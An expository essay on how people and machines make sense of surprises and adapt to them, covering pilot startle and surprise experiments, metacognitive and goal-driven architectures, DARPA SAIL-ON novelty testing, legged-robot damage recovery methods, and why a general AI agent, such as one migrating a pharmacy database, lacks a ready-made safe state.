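When surprised, people investigate as animals do, but they also form an explanation. Klein, Moon and Hoffman described this process in 2006 in their data/frame theory. A frame is an explanatory structure, such as a story, map or diagnosis, that accounts for the evidence and guides the search for more. The main claim of Gary Klein's *Data-Frame Theory* is that people make sense of events by fitting data into a frame and fitting a frame around the data.

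A driver near the Japanese coast in 2011 might have gone through the whole process in a minute. The cars ahead stop, and the driver takes it for an ordinary traffic jam. When a siren sounds, the driver can elaborate the frame by supposing that an accident caused the jam and an ambulance is on its way. Then the cars in front start to turn round, which people don't usually do for an ambulance, so the driver has reason to question the frame. The driver remembers tsunami drills and realises that a tsunami warning would explain the jam, the siren and the U-turns.

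The frame also determines what counts as evidence. A driver who thinks they are in a traffic jam watches the brake lights ahead, while one who suspects a tsunami looks towards the sea. This is efficient, since nobody can look at everything, but a person with the wrong frame may never look where the contrary evidence is.

A contributor to *How Experts Sensemake*, a discussion on Commoncog's forum for business readers, says that experts and novices construct, elaborate, question and replace frames in the same ways. If that is right, experts owe their advantage to the frames they have available. A general procedure for handling surprises would then be of little use to a machine without a good stock of explanations.

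### What surprise does to airline pilots

Aviation psychologists have tested parts of this account. They distinguish surprise, a mismatch between events and expectations, from startle, a bodily reaction to something sudden, intense or threatening. A slow fuel leak can surprise a pilot without startling anyone, while a thunderclap can startle even a pilot who expected it.

In *The Influence of Surprise on Upset Recovery Performance in Airline Pilots*, Landman, Groen and colleagues (2017) put 20 airline pilots through the same stall twice in a moving simulator. An aircraft stalls when its wings meet the air at too steep an angle and lose lift, and the pilot has to push the nose down before doing much else. The participants had a briefing on the recovery procedure and practised on eight upsets, four of them stalls.

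The researchers told the pilots that one of the two test stalls would come when they crossed a landmark. Before the other, they said that a new part of the session, about illusions of movement, had begun, and asked the pilots to rate their motion sickness on a scale low in the cockpit. While the pilots were looking at the scale, a sudden tailwind cut the airspeed by 75 knots in five seconds, as it did in the expected stall. Half the pilots had the surprise stall first and half had it second.

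| Part of the recovery | Expected stall | Surprise stall |
|---|---|---|
| Switched off the automatic throttle early | 11 of 20 pilots | 6 of 20 |
| Began by pushing the nose down | 16 | 6 |
| Lowered and raised the nose at the right time and by the right amount | 10 | 5 |
| Used the trim to help hold the nose down | 9 | 3 |

Fourteen of the 20 pilots met fewer of these criteria when the stall surprised them, and none met more. Their average response time rose from 2.0 to 4.1 seconds. Yet every pilot recovered, and on average they lost only 186 feet (57 metres) more height than in the expected stall.

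Looking away from the instruments must have caused some of the delay, but it explains the wrong order of actions less convincingly. The wrong order fits the idea that pilots had to replace one frame before they could recall the procedure belonging to another. One pilot reported that they had a different "mental image" of what was coming and "had to switch". The pilots' anxiety ratings did not differ significantly between the two stalls, so fear is unlikely to be the main cause. But many pilots also missed steps in the stall they expected, which suggests that their practice had been too short. Landman and colleagues accept that full training might protect pilots from the effect.

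*A narrative review of the interconnection between pilot acute stress* describes a test in which Casner and colleagues found that 18 pilots responded later and less correctly to a stall, a wind shear or an engine failure when they did not expect it. The team took no physiological measurements, so startle could also have contributed, according to the review.

A pilot's reaction to surprise can be fatal in a real emergency. *Effects of unexpected event urgency and flight scenario familiarity* recounts how the crew of Colgan Air Flight 3407 reacted to an unexpected stall near Buffalo, New York, in 2009 by pulling the nose up and overriding the automatic system meant to lower it. The aircraft crashed. A research report for the European regulator EASA warns that startled or surprised pilots may abandon well-learned procedures and do the first thing that comes to mind.

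Chen, Landman and colleagues (2026) tried to separate the effects of startle and surprise in *Relationships Between Pilots’ Startle and Surprise Responses and Information-Processing Performance*. Twenty-six pilots flew eight scenarios, including an engine failure, a lightning strike and shifting cargo, while listening to a string of digits and clicking a button once for odd numbers and twice for even ones. They answered 49 milliseconds later for each extra point of startle on a five-point scale. Surprise had no significant effect of its own. Pilots did answer more slowly on average in the more surprising scenarios, but these also tended to be more startling, and some required hard manual flying. Chen and colleagues suggest that the surprises may have been too easy for the pilots to explain.

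A robot has no startle reflex, and its software can look up a procedure as quickly in an emergency as at any other time. But like the pilots who thought they were taking part in a test of illusions, it can only look up the right procedure if it has the right frame.

### Practising without knowing what comes next

Airlines can change how pilots practise, even though they cannot train them for every emergency. A simulator experiment in 2018 compared two ways of teaching 20 airline pilots to handle a light aircraft with more thrust on one side than the other. Both groups of ten flew 14 practice runs with a failed engine or a failed rudder. Pilots in one group repeated the same failures in a fixed order and were told in advance what would go wrong. For the other group, the instructors mixed the failures, varied the wind, the timing and the side of the engine failure, and usually explained the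 problem only after the first attempt.

The pilots then had to fly a circuit at an unfamiliar airport. During take-off the right engine gradually lost more than half its thrust, and later the rudder lost most of its effect. In this condition the aircraft rolls out of control if it flies too slowly with too much power on one side. Nobody had taught the pilots how to land it, so they had to work out that they should land faster than usual or come down steeply with little power. Nine of the ten pilots with varied practice landed on the runway, compared with two of the ten with predictable practice. Four pilots in the group with predictable practice lost control in the air. Three pilots in that group responded to a loss of roll control by adding power, which made it worse.

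The difference is large for a small study. The experimenters moved three relatively experienced pilots into the predictable group to balance the groups, which if anything should have narrowed the gap. But the test came shortly after the practice, so it is unclear how long the benefit lasts.

In a second test, the airspeed display began to show a false, falling speed, a fault unrelated to uneven thrust. Both groups took about two minutes to identify the problem, with no significant difference between them. Varied practice had apparently given the pilots a better understanding of one principle, which they could apply in circumstances they hadn't practised. There is no sign that it made them better at dealing with surprises in general.

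Pilots may also learn from letting an emergency develop. Landman (2023) compared pilots who had caused stalls themselves during training with pilots who had started from a paused stall and recovered at once. In a later surprise test, the first group pushed the nose down less aggressively but felt more time pressure.

Developers of driverless cars vary their training data for a similar reason and should probably expect a similar limit. A car trained on many kinds of roadworks may cope with a new layout of cones, but there is no particular reason to expect that training to help it in a flood.

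### Note, assess, guide

Michael Anderson and Donald Perlis proposed in 2005 that machines should use metacognition, monitoring their own reasoning in roughly the way people do. In their metacognitive loop, the machine notes an anomaly, assesses what kind of problem it is, and guides itself to a response. The loop is separate from the program that does the ordinary work, and checks whether that program's expectations come true.

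For example, a hospital robot might be carrying medicine down a corridor at 1 metre a second. After 20 seconds, it should have gone 20 metres. Its wheels have turned far enough for that, but its lidar puts it only 8 metres along. In normal use, the two measurements never differ by more than 1 metre, so the loop notes an anomaly.

Next it assesses the anomaly by comparing possible causes with the other readings.

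| Possible cause | Distance by wheels | Distance by lidar | Motor current |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slippery floor | 20 m | 8 m | low |
| Something caught under the robot | 8 m | 8 m | high |
| Lidar fault | 20 m | 8 m (wrong) | normal |

A low motor current points to a slippery floor. The wheel readings already rule out a snag, but a robot that compared only wheels and lidar could not tell a slippery floor from a faulty lidar. It could check by reading the number on the nearest door. The last step of the loop is to guide the response: the robot should slow down and stop trusting its wheel counts if the floor is slippery, but trust them more if the lidar is faulty.

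In later versions, Anderson, Perlis and their colleagues linked general classes of symptom, failure and response, so that different machines could use parts of the same loop. A disagreement between two sensors, for example, means much the same thing in a hospital robot as in a submarine. They tried an early version of the loop on a program that learned by trial and error where to find rewards in a grid of 64 squares. When the researchers changed the rewards, a learner with the loop could detect that its expectations had failed and start exploring again, while a learner without it continued for a while with habits that no longer worked. This is a fair test of noticing and reacting, although moving a reward on a grid is a much simpler change than most that a robot will face.

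### When the goal should change

The metacognitive loop helps the hospital robot keep delivering medicine. But if the floor is wet, a pipe may have burst, and a patient could slip. Goal-driven autonomy, which Molineaux, Klenk and Aha introduced in 2010, lets a machine adopt goals that nobody assigned to it.

The method has four steps, which the robot can follow from the same readings. It detects a discrepancy between its expected position and the observed one. It looks for a hidden fact that would explain the discrepancy, in this case water on the floor. It uses that explanation to form a new goal, which is to keep people off the wet stretch until staff arrive. Finally, it manages its two goals, guarding the wet stretch and delivering the medicine. If the medicine is a routine refill, the robot can stay and flash its lights. If a patient needs the medicine within minutes, it should send a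 warning and find another corridor.

The explanation matters because the same readings can call for different goals. A robot that replanned without first explaining the discrepancy might choose a route with better grip and leave the water as a hazard for others. If a lidar fault were the cause, guarding the corridor would be pointless.

Molineaux, Klenk and Aha built the four steps into ARTUE, a program that directed vessels in a US Navy training simulation. When something unexpected happened, ARTUE searched for assumptions about things it had not observed that would make the event predictable. It then used rules written by its designers to propose new goals and give each a level of urgency. The team compared the full program with versions that lacked some of its components, and concluded that every component was necessary for its performance.

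That comparison supports the design because it shows that explaining a surprise adds something to replanning. It doesn't show how ARTUE would have fared in a situation its designers had not thought of. The program could explain a surprise only with events they had described to it, and adopt only goals for which they had written a rule. In the hospital, a robot with no description of water on floors would have to attribute its surprise to the lidar fault. Molineaux and Aha later addressed part of this problem with a program that guesses at a model of an unknown event after a surprise. In simulation, its plans were then more efficient than those of a program that did not learn from surprises.

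### SAIL-ON and surprises that developers did not choose

A research team that writes both a program and the surprises used to test it cannot easily show that the program handles the unforeseen. In 2019 DARPA, the research agency of the US Department of Defense, started a programme called SAIL-ON in which some teams built agents and others built the test environments, which included a Minecraft-like world, Monopoly and a copy of Angry Birds. The teams that built the environments also prepared changes to them, which they kept hidden from the agents' developers.

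The programme treated novelty as a violation of the assumptions in an agent's model of the world. It sorted the changes by what they affected, such as objects, other agents, actions, relations or the rules of the environment. In the Minecraft-like world, for example, a familiar tree might stop yielding wood, or a rival might begin to take the agent's materials. *NovelGym* (2024), which provides a similar environment for testing such agents, notes that novelty depends on the agent. A change in the colour of a wall is not new to an agent that cannot perceive colour. *Neuro-Symbolic World Models for Adapting to Open World Novelty* (Balloch, Peng and colleagues, 2023) defines novelty more narrowly, as a sudden change in the mechanics or properties of an environment.

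A typical trial was a long series of games. The early games were normal, but at a point the agent did not know in advance, the testers introduced a change that applied to all the remaining games. The agent had to report that something was new, and it got credit for a detection only if it reported after the change and had raised no false alarm before it.

This rule is strict. If a trial begins with 50 normal games and an agent raises a false alarm in 1% of normal games, its chance of getting through all 50 without a false alarm is $0.99^{50}$, or about 61%. It would therefore fail nearly two trials in five before anything new had happened. Unlike most tests of anomaly detectors, the rule rewards the low false-alarm rates that vehicles need.

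The testers scored recovery by comparing performance after the change with performance before it:

$$R=\frac{\text{performance after the change}}{\text{performance before the change}}.$$

If an agent completed 80% of its tasks before the change and 60% afterwards, $R$ is 0.75. A score is impressive only if an agent that does not adapt scores much lower. An agent that ignored the change might also score 0.75 because the change did little harm, or above 1 because the change made the game easier.

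Many teams used planners with explicit rules, because a failure can then be traced to a particular rule or observation. *RAPid-Learn* (2022) describes the usual form. Each action, or operator, has preconditions $\psi$ that must hold beforehand and effects $\omega$ that should hold afterwards. "Chop tree" might require an axe and a tree in front of the agent, and should leave the agent with a log. If the preconditions appear to hold but no log appears, either the agent's model of chopping is wrong or it has misperceived the axe or the tree. The failure casts no doubt on its rules for walking or opening doors. A single neural network that turns images into actions has no separate rules to check in this way.

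Goel and colleagues (2024) built one of the fuller systems. According to *Industrial brain* (2025), it combines symbolic planning, counterfactual reasoning, reinforcement learning and computer vision to detect novelties and adjust to them. Computer vision can pick out an object that the planner's rules don't name. Counterfactual reasoning helps to find the cause of a failure by working out what would have happened if a suspected fact had been different. When no known action works, the agent uses reinforcement learning to search for a new one by trial and error. Goel and colleagues report that their agents completed tasks in Minecraft-like environments despite changes that the testers had concealed from the development team.

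This is better evidence than ARTUE's about novel situations in the strict sense, since the developers had not foreseen these changes. But they knew the game and knew that a change would come at some point. Each change also lasted for many games, and an agent that failed could start the next game unharmed. The score rewards an agent that loses ten games and then masters the new rules, but ten losses would matter far more for a vehicle.

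Work since the programme has moved towards robots. *Curiosity-Driven Imagination* (2025) combines planning with curiosity-driven exploration and adds newly discovered operators to the planner. In the paper's own comparison, the method needed less experience than earlier hybrid methods to adapt to novelties in robotic pick-and-place tasks.

### Explanations from language models

Every program described so far can only use explanations that engineers wrote or that the machine learned in its own limited environment. Language models can draw on a far wider range. Given a camera image of the hospital corridor, a current model could suggest that somebody has just mopped, that a cleaning product has spilled or that the floor has been freshly waxed, even if no engineer had listed these causes. If experts owe their advantage to the frames they know, this wider range is a substantial gain.

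FORTRESS and the harbour tests, both from 2025, only partly support the idea. They tested whether a model could spot a hazard or pick an acceptable response, but not whether it could identify the hidden cause of a machine's own failure. That is the harder part of diagnosis, because the cause may not be visible in any picture.

A language model can also produce a fluent explanation from a false description. The 2023 driving monitor repeated its object detector's mistakes in this way, and a model that works from images still depends on what the camera shows. The hospital robot should therefore treat each suggestion as a hypothesis and work out what else would be true if it were correct. If someone has just mopped, there may be a yellow warning sign, the wheels should grip again after a few metres, and the motor current should be low. If the lidar is at fault, the door numbers will not match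 its readings. The robot can use its ordinary sensors to decide between the explanations. The planner can then apply the stopping rule to each remaining explanation, whatever its source.

### When people hold on to the wrong frame

Engineers who copy human sense-making also risk copying its best-known fault, fixation, in which a person keeps explaining away new evidence against a frame.

The crash of Air France Flight 447 in June 2009 shows how a trained crew can fail to make sense of a surprise. Ice blocked the aircraft's speed sensors over the Atlantic, and the autopilot switched itself off. The pilot at the controls pulled the nose up until the aircraft stalled. It fell for about three and a half minutes, and all 228 people on board died. The stall warning sounded repeatedly, but the crew never identified the stall. The warning also gave misleading feedback. When the measured speed fell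 very low, the software rejected the readings as invalid and the warning stopped. When the pilot lowered the nose, which was the correct response, the readings became valid again and the warning resumed.

A robot can fixate without any stress at all. Suppose the hospital robot's lidar has often had brief glitches, so at the start a glitch is 99 times as likely as a slippery floor. Suppose also that each further five seconds of disagreement between wheels and lidar is four times as likely on a slippery floor as with a glitch. If the readings are independent, the odds of a slippery floor after $n$ of them are

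$$\frac{4^n}{99}.$$

After three readings, the chance of a slippery floor is 39%. After four it is 72%, and the robot should change its explanation. But if the software treats every disagreement as a separate event, the chance restarts from 1% each time and never gets above 4%, so the robot would keep reporting glitches while its wheels spun. Designers therefore have to make the software keep a running record of what each explanation has failed to predict, including the discrepancies it dismissed.

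The data/frame theory describes how people question and replace frames, but it doesn't specify how much contrary evidence should be enough, so the factor of four and the starting odds have to come from engineering data. The theory is an analogy here, as is the comparison between an alarmed robot and a frightened rat. Controlled experiments do support some of the borrowed ideas, most clearly the value of varied practice. Programs such as ARTUE also show that explaining a discrepancy can improve a machine's choice of goal, but how well these programs work doesn't depend on how people reason.

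Accumulating evidence also fails if the true cause is missing from the list. An explanation that starts with a probability of zero stays at zero, however many readings support it. Designers can allow for this by adding an entry for "some other cause". Suppose this entry starts at 1%, and each reading is ten times as likely under some other cause as under the best explanation on the list. After two such readings the chance of some other cause is about 50%, and after three it is 91%. The robot then has good reason to slow down, warn the staff and stop relying on its listed explanations, even though it has no better one.

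The factor of ten is a guess, because nobody has data on how unknown causes behave. If designers set it too high, the robot will reject sound explanations after every odd reading, and if they set it too low, the robot will keep the lidar fault as its explanation. Even when the robot correctly concludes that none of its explanations fits, it still has to deliver medicine with wheels that no longer do what its model predicts.

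## Learning a new way to act after damage or change

The hospital robot could try several ways of driving and keep whichever one gets it down the corridor, without finding out what went wrong. Engineers have studied this approach mostly on legged robots, which can break in many ways and can often still walk after losing a leg. *Robots that can adapt like animals* (Cully, Clune and colleagues, 2014) points out that the usual alternative, a diagnosis followed by a contingency plan, fails if the diagnosis is wrong or nobody has prepared the right plan. Trial and error needs neither a diagnosis nor a prepared plan, but it can be slow. A survey in *Fast Damage Recovery in Robotics with the T-Resilience Algorithm* (Koos, Cully and Mouret, 2013) found that earlier learning experiments on legged robots took between 20 minutes and 25 hours. A damaged robot needs a way to learn from far fewer trials.

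### Inferring the shape of a damaged body

In 2006 Josh Bongard, Victor Zykov and Hod Lipson demonstrated a four-legged robot that inferred the shape of its own body from test movements. Bongard told Scientific American that a planetary rover could not make hundreds of thousands of attempts, because it "may damage itself further or fall off a cliff". The team therefore made the robot choose each movement for the information it would provide.

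The robot makes a random movement and records how far its body tilts. Its software then builds 15 candidate self-models, which are simulations of how its parts might fit together, and adjusts them to fit the reading. Next it searches for the movement for which the models' predictions differ most. The robot carries out that movement, and the software revises the models to fit all the readings so far. After 16 movements, the software uses the most accurate model to search for a way to walk.

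An invented example shows why disagreement is useful. Suppose the robot has three self-models and can choose between two movements.

| Self-model | Tilt if it lifts the left leg | Tilt if it pushes with the right leg |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing is broken | 6° | 2° |
| Right leg is shorter | 7° | 9° |
| Right leg is gone | 7° | 17° |

The robot pushes with its right leg because lifting the left would reveal almost nothing. If the robot tilts by 10°, the best explanation is a shortened leg.

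The real robot lost the lower part of one leg. Over 30 runs, its estimates of the remaining length were off by an average of 2.2 centimetres, compared with about 5 centimetres when it chose its movements at random. It could then plan a new gait and move forward again. But the software started from a good model of the intact body and changed only the sizes of the limbs, so this was a kind of damage it could represent. When the robot had to discover its whole layout from nothing, it succeeded in 13 of 30 runs.

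### Keeping the old model and learning where it fails

A robot can avoid relying on a broken part without knowing which part is broken. The T-Resilience method of Koos and colleagues keeps a simulator of the intact robot and learns which gaits work equally well in the simulator and on the damaged machine. If $c$ is a set of control settings, the mismatch is

$$T(c)=\left|F_{\text{sim}}(c)-F_{\text{real}}(c)\right|,$$

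where $F$ is the distance the robot covers in three seconds. The robot can measure $T$ only for gaits it has tried. For all the others, the software predicts $T$ from the simulated pattern of feet touching the ground.

Meanwhile, an evolutionary search improves a population of 100 gaits in the simulator over 1,000 rounds. It favours gaits that are fast, that should transfer to the real robot, and that differ from one another. Every 40 rounds, the robot tries a randomly chosen gait from the population and updates its predictions of $T$, for 25 tests in all. Finally, it tries the fastest simulated gait with a predicted mismatch below 10 centimetres, and keeps the best gait it has tested.

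Suppose a six-legged robot is missing a middle leg. A gait that uses all six legs might cover 78 centimetres in the simulator but 10 in reality, while a gait that keeps that leg off the ground might cover 50 in the simulator and 46 in reality. After a few such results, the search moves away from gaits that put weight on the missing leg.

Koos and colleagues tested five kinds of damage on a six-legged robot: an unpowered leg, a shortened leg, a missing hind leg, a missing middle leg, and two missing legs. The standard gait covered 78 centimetres in three seconds on the intact robot but at most 26 after damage. Their T-Resilience algorithm found gaits that typically covered between 30 and 65 centimetres in the same time. Each search took about 20 minutes, of which about 6 were spent on experiments with the robot and the rest on computation.

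They also ran their own version of the 2006 self-modelling method. It found no working gait for any of the three kinds of damage they tried it on. It sometimes got the robot's shape wrong, and gaits that worked in its simulations failed on the real robot. These results don't show that self-modelling cannot work, because they ran each test only five times and their robot had 18 motors, while the original robot had eight.

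T-Resilience had trouble with the missing hind leg. About half the test gaits tipped the robot over, and the software ignored those tests, so it learned little from them. In this case it did no better than a simple local search given the same time, although it might have done better with more than five runs. Fast gaits for the intact body usually relied on the hind legs, so the old model kept producing gaits that could not work.

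### A map of gaits made in advance

Intelligent trial and error, a method developed by Cully and colleagues, does most of its searching before anything breaks. It first builds a map of different ways to walk. For a six-legged robot, they sorted gaits by the share of time each leg spends on the ground, rounded to 0, 25, 50, 75 or 100%. That gives $5^6=15{,}625$ possible types. A program makes random changes to gaits already in the map, simulates the results and keeps the fastest gait of each type.

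Building one map took 40 million simulations and two weeks on a 16-core computer, and produced about 13,000 gaits. The map keeps the fastest limp of each type, which a search for the single fastest gait would discard.

When the real robot slows down by more than a set amount, it starts trying gaits from the map. After each trial it updates its predictions with a Gaussian process, the kind of statistical model that chose emergency commands for the simulated car in an earlier section. The predicted speed of gait $x$ after $t$ trials is

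$$\mu_t(x)=m(x)+\mathbf{k}^{\top}\mathbf{K}^{-1}(\mathbf{y}-\mathbf{m}).$$

Here $m(x)$ is the map's predicted speed for gait $x$, $\mathbf{y}$ lists the speeds measured so far, and $\mathbf{m}$ lists the map's predictions for those gaits. The vector $\mathbf{k}$ gives the similarity of $x$ to each gait tested, and the matrix $\mathbf{K}$ gives the similarities among the tested gaits, plus a small allowance for measurement noise. When a gait turns out slower than predicted, the update therefore lowers the predictions for similar gaits and has little effect on dissimilar ones.

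The robot next tries the gait with the highest value of

$$\mu_t(x)+\kappa\,\sigma_t(x),$$

where $\sigma_t(x)$ is the uncertainty of the prediction. Cully and colleagues set $\kappa$ to 0.05 for walking, a low value, because the map had already done most of the exploring. The search ends when the best measured speed is at least 90% of the highest speed still predicted for any gait, or after 20 trials.

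Suppose a robot has lost its left middle leg and its map contains only three gaits. It tries the standard tripod gait, which was predicted to reach 0.32 metres a second, but reaches only 0.04, an error of −0.28. If noise is negligible, the predicted speed of a gait with similarity $k$ to the tripod changes by $-0.28k$, and its uncertainty falls from 1 to $\sqrt{1-k^2}$.

| Gait | Speed in map (m/s) | Similarity to tripod | New prediction (m/s) | Prediction plus uncertainty term |
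|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tripod | 0.32 | 1 | 0.04 | 0.04 |
| Slight variation on the tripod | 0.30 | 0.8 | 0.08 | 0.11 |
| Limp with the left middle leg raised | 0.25 | 0.1 | 0.22 | 0.27 |

The robot tries the limp next. If it reaches 0.24 metres a second, neither of the other gaits is likely to be faster, so the search ends after two trials.

On the real robot, Cully and colleagues ran 40 experiments in each of six conditions.

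| Condition | Standard gait (m/s) | Median after learning (m/s) |
|---|---|---|
| Undamaged | 0.24 | 0.32 |
| One leg shortened by half | 0.04 | 0.24 |
| One leg unpowered | 0.03 | 0.22 |
| One leg missing | 0.04 | 0.21 |
| Two legs missing | 0.05 | 0.17 |
| Makeshift repair to one leg | 0.12 | 0.30 |

For the four kinds of damage, the robot typically needed 8 trials and 66 seconds. The slowest 5% of runs took more than 134 seconds, slightly longer than the two minutes claimed in the paper's summary. Only 2 of the 240 runs reached the 20-trial limit. These results are much better than T-Resilience's, though they required two weeks of computer preparation beforehand.

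The map also limits what the robot can learn. When a damaged robot arm had to drop a ball into a bin, the method succeeded every time in 12 of 14 damage conditions. In the other two, it succeeded in 60% and 80% of runs, because the arm needed movements so unlike those of an intact arm that the map did not contain them, and more trials would not have added them.

Recovery also does not usually restore full performance. The hexapod with two missing legs walked at about half the speed it had learned when intact. In *Adaptive and Resilient Soft Tensegrity Robots*, a soft robot that had lost a spring found a new straight gait within 30 trials, but its typical speed was 6.5 centimetres a second instead of 11.5.

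Each trial also changes the conditions for the next one. A robot that has just stumbled may start its next gait off balance, and a good gait may then look bad. *Persistent Profile-Guided Reset-Free Recovery Improves Final Gait Selection after Irreversible Leg Damage* (2026) addresses this by never resetting the robot between short tests. The method also predicts how well each gait will hold up over repeated use. On 108 simulated tasks, it improved the final gait for robots with amputated legs, broken lower legs and locked joints. A robot on Mars would have to recover without resets, since nobody could set it upright.

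### Adjusting within a second

A robot that steps onto oil and will fall in the next second doesn't have time for even eight trials. In *RMA*, Kumar, Fu and colleagues (2021) therefore trained a controller to adjust while the robot walks. Their method, rapid motor adaptation, does all the learning in a simulator beforehand, so the real robot only has to infer which training conditions most resemble the present ones.

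Training has two stages. In the first, the simulator gives the controller information that a real robot would not have: 17 numbers describing friction, payload, the strength of each motor and the height of the ground. A small network compresses these into eight numbers, $z_t$, and the controller learns to walk using them. In the second stage, another network, $\phi$, learns to estimate $z_t$ from the last half-second of the robot's states $x$ and actions $a$:

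$$\hat z_t=\phi(x_{t-50:t-1},\,a_{t-50:t-1}).$$

Training minimises $\lVert \hat z_t-z_t\rVert^2$, which is possible because the simulator supplies the true $z_t$. During this stage, the robot walks using the network's own estimates, which are poor at first, so the network also learns from stumbles. On the real robot, the network updates its estimate 10 times a second, and the controller sends commands 100 times a second.

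The method works because a leg responds to the same command differently under different conditions. If the controller commands a joint to move 10 degrees and it moves only 7, the robot may be carrying a load or its motor may be weak. The controller doesn't need to distinguish between these causes if the remedy for both is to push harder. In simulation, the method succeeded in 73.5% of runs, while a controller that estimated the 17 physical quantities themselves succeeded in 56.5%. The success rate was 52.1% without adaptation and 76.2% with the true $z_t$.

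Those simulated tests went only slightly beyond training, with payloads up to 7 kilograms instead of 6. In real-world tests, a 12-kilogram quadruped carried up to 12 kilograms with a high success rate, twice the heaviest load in training. It had never trained on sinking ground, vegetation or stairs, yet it crossed sand, mud and tall plants without a failure and got down a hiking trail's steps in 70% of trials. It also crossed an oily plastic sheet in 90% of runs, but this test was less novel because training had included very slippery ground.

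Engineers soon extended the idea to other machines. *Adapting Rapid Motor Adaptation for Bipedal Robots* (2022) added a training stage in which the controller learns to cope with imperfect estimates, and tested the method on Cassie, a life-sized two-legged robot. *DexFormer* (2026) lists later versions for robot arms and for hands that rotate objects.

Rapid motor adaptation does much worse with kinds of damage it has not practised. *Generalized Locomotion in Out-of-distribution Conditions with Robust Transformer* (2025) trained controllers with faults in some joints and tested them with faults in others. In one comparison, the robot using rapid motor adaptation fell quickly in two of three such failures. The half-second of motion probably showed that something was wrong, but the controller had no practised response.

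### Changes that training left out

Many recent robots cope with changes that their designers included in training but never measured on the real machine. *Learning Fault-Tolerant Locomotion with Adaptive Gait Timing* (2026), for example, trains a 68-kilogram quadruped in simulation to keep walking when a joint loses power. This is useful, but in Woods's terms it is robustness, since the designers allowed for the fault.

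*LocoFormer* (2025) provides stronger evidence. It trains one controller on many robot bodies and gives it a long memory of its own recent movements. When the researchers locked a real quadruped's knee, it learned to walk on its other three legs, although the training set contained no three-legged robots. After they cut off a robot's lower legs, it took tens of seconds to start walking on its knees. The controller had not trained on this body either. This is much longer than rapid motor adaptation takes, and about as long as a quick search by intelligent trial and error. However, the controller had practised with many other bodies, and some of that experience presumably carried over.

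In *Rapid Embodiment Adaptation for Quadrupedal Locomotion* (2026), a robot with a stiff front leg used it as a crutch. With the leg's joints limited to 30% of their normal range, the robot walked steadily, while a controller without adaptation failed. At 10%, the robot sometimes failed too, but it lasted longer and went further than that controller. The robot estimates a set of physical quantities that its designers chose, so it would have more difficulty representing a change outside that set.

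Humanoid robots must also handle objects that may be heavier than they look. *SplitAdapter* (2026) estimates the mass of a box separately from other changes in how the robot moves, and it helped a real humanoid lift heavy boxes better. The humanoid in *VAIC* (2026) shifted its balance and grip to handle payload weights that its training had not modelled.

General-purpose robot policies, large networks trained to do many tasks, are expensive to retrain for each robot. *RoboAda* (2026) leaves the policy unchanged and corrects how the robot carries out its plans. It compares the robot's actual motion with how several hypothetical bodies would have moved, and gives more weight to those that fit. Across five policies, this more than doubled the average success rate under physical changes. As with the hospital robot's list of causes, the right body may be missing from the list. In *Scouting the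 Dynamics Gap*, Li, Geng and colleagues (2026) also use the outcomes of actions, but their policy learns its own internal description of the physics instead of relying on a list of bodies.

If there is time, a robot can gather new data instead. The legged robot in *Beyond Domain Randomization* (2026) at first failed every trial with a 15-kilogram load and every trial on oiled plastic. The researchers collected about 30 minutes of real movement for each condition, used it to correct a learned model of the robot's dynamics, and retrained the controller inside that model. The robot then succeeded in four of five trials with the load and all five on the oil. Five trials are too few to distinguish an 80% success rate from 50%, but the improvement from zero is convincing. By the final tests, however, these conditions were no longer new to the controller.

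### When a robot can afford to learn

All the methods that learn from trials require the robot to measure how well it is doing, and even a measure as simple as walking speed can go wrong. Koos and colleagues found that a simple local search sometimes settled on gaits that made the camera software greatly overestimate the distance covered. T-Resilience avoided these gaits because the readings did not match the simulator's predictions. Cully and colleagues also got false readings when damaged robots flipped over and the camera software measured a jump of several metres, so they counted impossible distances as zero.

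The robot must also survive its failed trials. A small hexapod that falls over in a laboratory can usually get up, or somebody can lift it, but damage is a concern even there. When a controller failed badly, Kumar and colleagues stopped after two trials to protect the hardware. They also warn that collecting even three to five minutes of walking data on rocky ground may not be practical.

A car on a public road rarely meets this condition. Suppose a damaged steering system makes a car pull to one side, and the car needs eight trials to find a new way to steer, as the hexapod typically did to walk. If each trial lasts five seconds at 15 metres a second, the car covers 600 metres while it learns. Suppose also that the first seven trials fail, and that each failure has a 1% chance of causing a serious crash. The chance of at least one crash is then

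$$1-0.99^7\approx 6.8\%.$$

The stopping rule's penalties are 1,000 units for a crash, 50 for stopping in a freeway lane and 1 for stopping on a quiet street. With these values, the search has an average penalty of 68 units, so stopping is better in both places. The search would be better only if the chance of a crash per failed trial were below about 0.7% on the freeway or about 0.014% on the quiet street. The car also can't determine this chance beforehand, because it hasn't yet learned what its steering does. Much of the harm would fall on other road users, who have not agreed to the experiment.

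A car could still test its brakes and steering at walking pace in an empty depot, or try new manoeuvres in a simulator. It could also use the approach of rapid motor adaptation to estimate the road's grip from its recent motion, without any trials. This would improve the deceleration figure that a backup controller relies on, but gentle driving on a straight road reveals little about how much grip is left for an emergency stop. Learning new ways to steer would not have helped the robotaxis that drove into construction zones in 2026, because nothing suggests that they had lost control of their steering or brakes.

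Finally, these methods work only if the goal stays the same. *FADA* (2026), which adapts humanoid robots from a small amount of new data, explicitly assumes that payload, ground contact and motors may change but the task does not. The walking robots likewise search only for a faster gait. If a rover loses a leg beside a crater, it might do better to stay where it is and send home the data it has collected. A search that scores only forward speed would never produce that choice, so some other part of the system, such as goal-driven autonomy, has to decide whether the rover should keep walking.

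## Why a general agent has no ready-made safe state

Fallbacks for cars and spacecraft depend on four preconditions. First, the machine works in a bounded domain, such as a set of mapped streets. Second, engineers know of a low-risk physical state within that domain, such as a car's minimal risk condition or a spacecraft's safe mode. Third, a monitor can recognise that state by measuring speed, position or the direction of the Sun. Fourth, someone can take over, such as a recovery crew or mission control. For example, a rover that has lost a leg beside a crater can at least stay where it is, because its engineers know that the ground will probably hold, and someone on Earth will read its messages.

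A general agent pursues many kinds of goals in many kinds of environment and has no fixed operational design domain. For example, an assistant built on a large language model might answer a company's emails in the morning and reorganise its servers in the afternoon. All four preconditions are doubtful for such an agent.

### An agent halfway through a database

Suppose an online pharmacy asks an agent to move its order database to a new server overnight. The agent locks the old database so that nothing changes during the copying, so the pharmacy cannot record new orders. Halfway through, the agent finds 4,000 orders with status code 9, which its instructions don't mention. They may be old test orders, or orders that a pharmacist held back because of a dangerous drug combination. The new system, which has no code 9, would release them for shipping.

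The pharmacy can limit the agent to these two servers, but that does not limit what the agent may find on them. The same agent may be booking flights the next day, so its developers cannot work out a single list of hazards that covers all its tasks.

The agent also has no physical state to aim for. Slowing down makes a car less dangerous, but if the agent halts, the lock stays on and keeps blocking orders. An hour earlier, before the agent set the lock, halting would have done no harm. Whether stopping is safe therefore depends on what the agent has already done.

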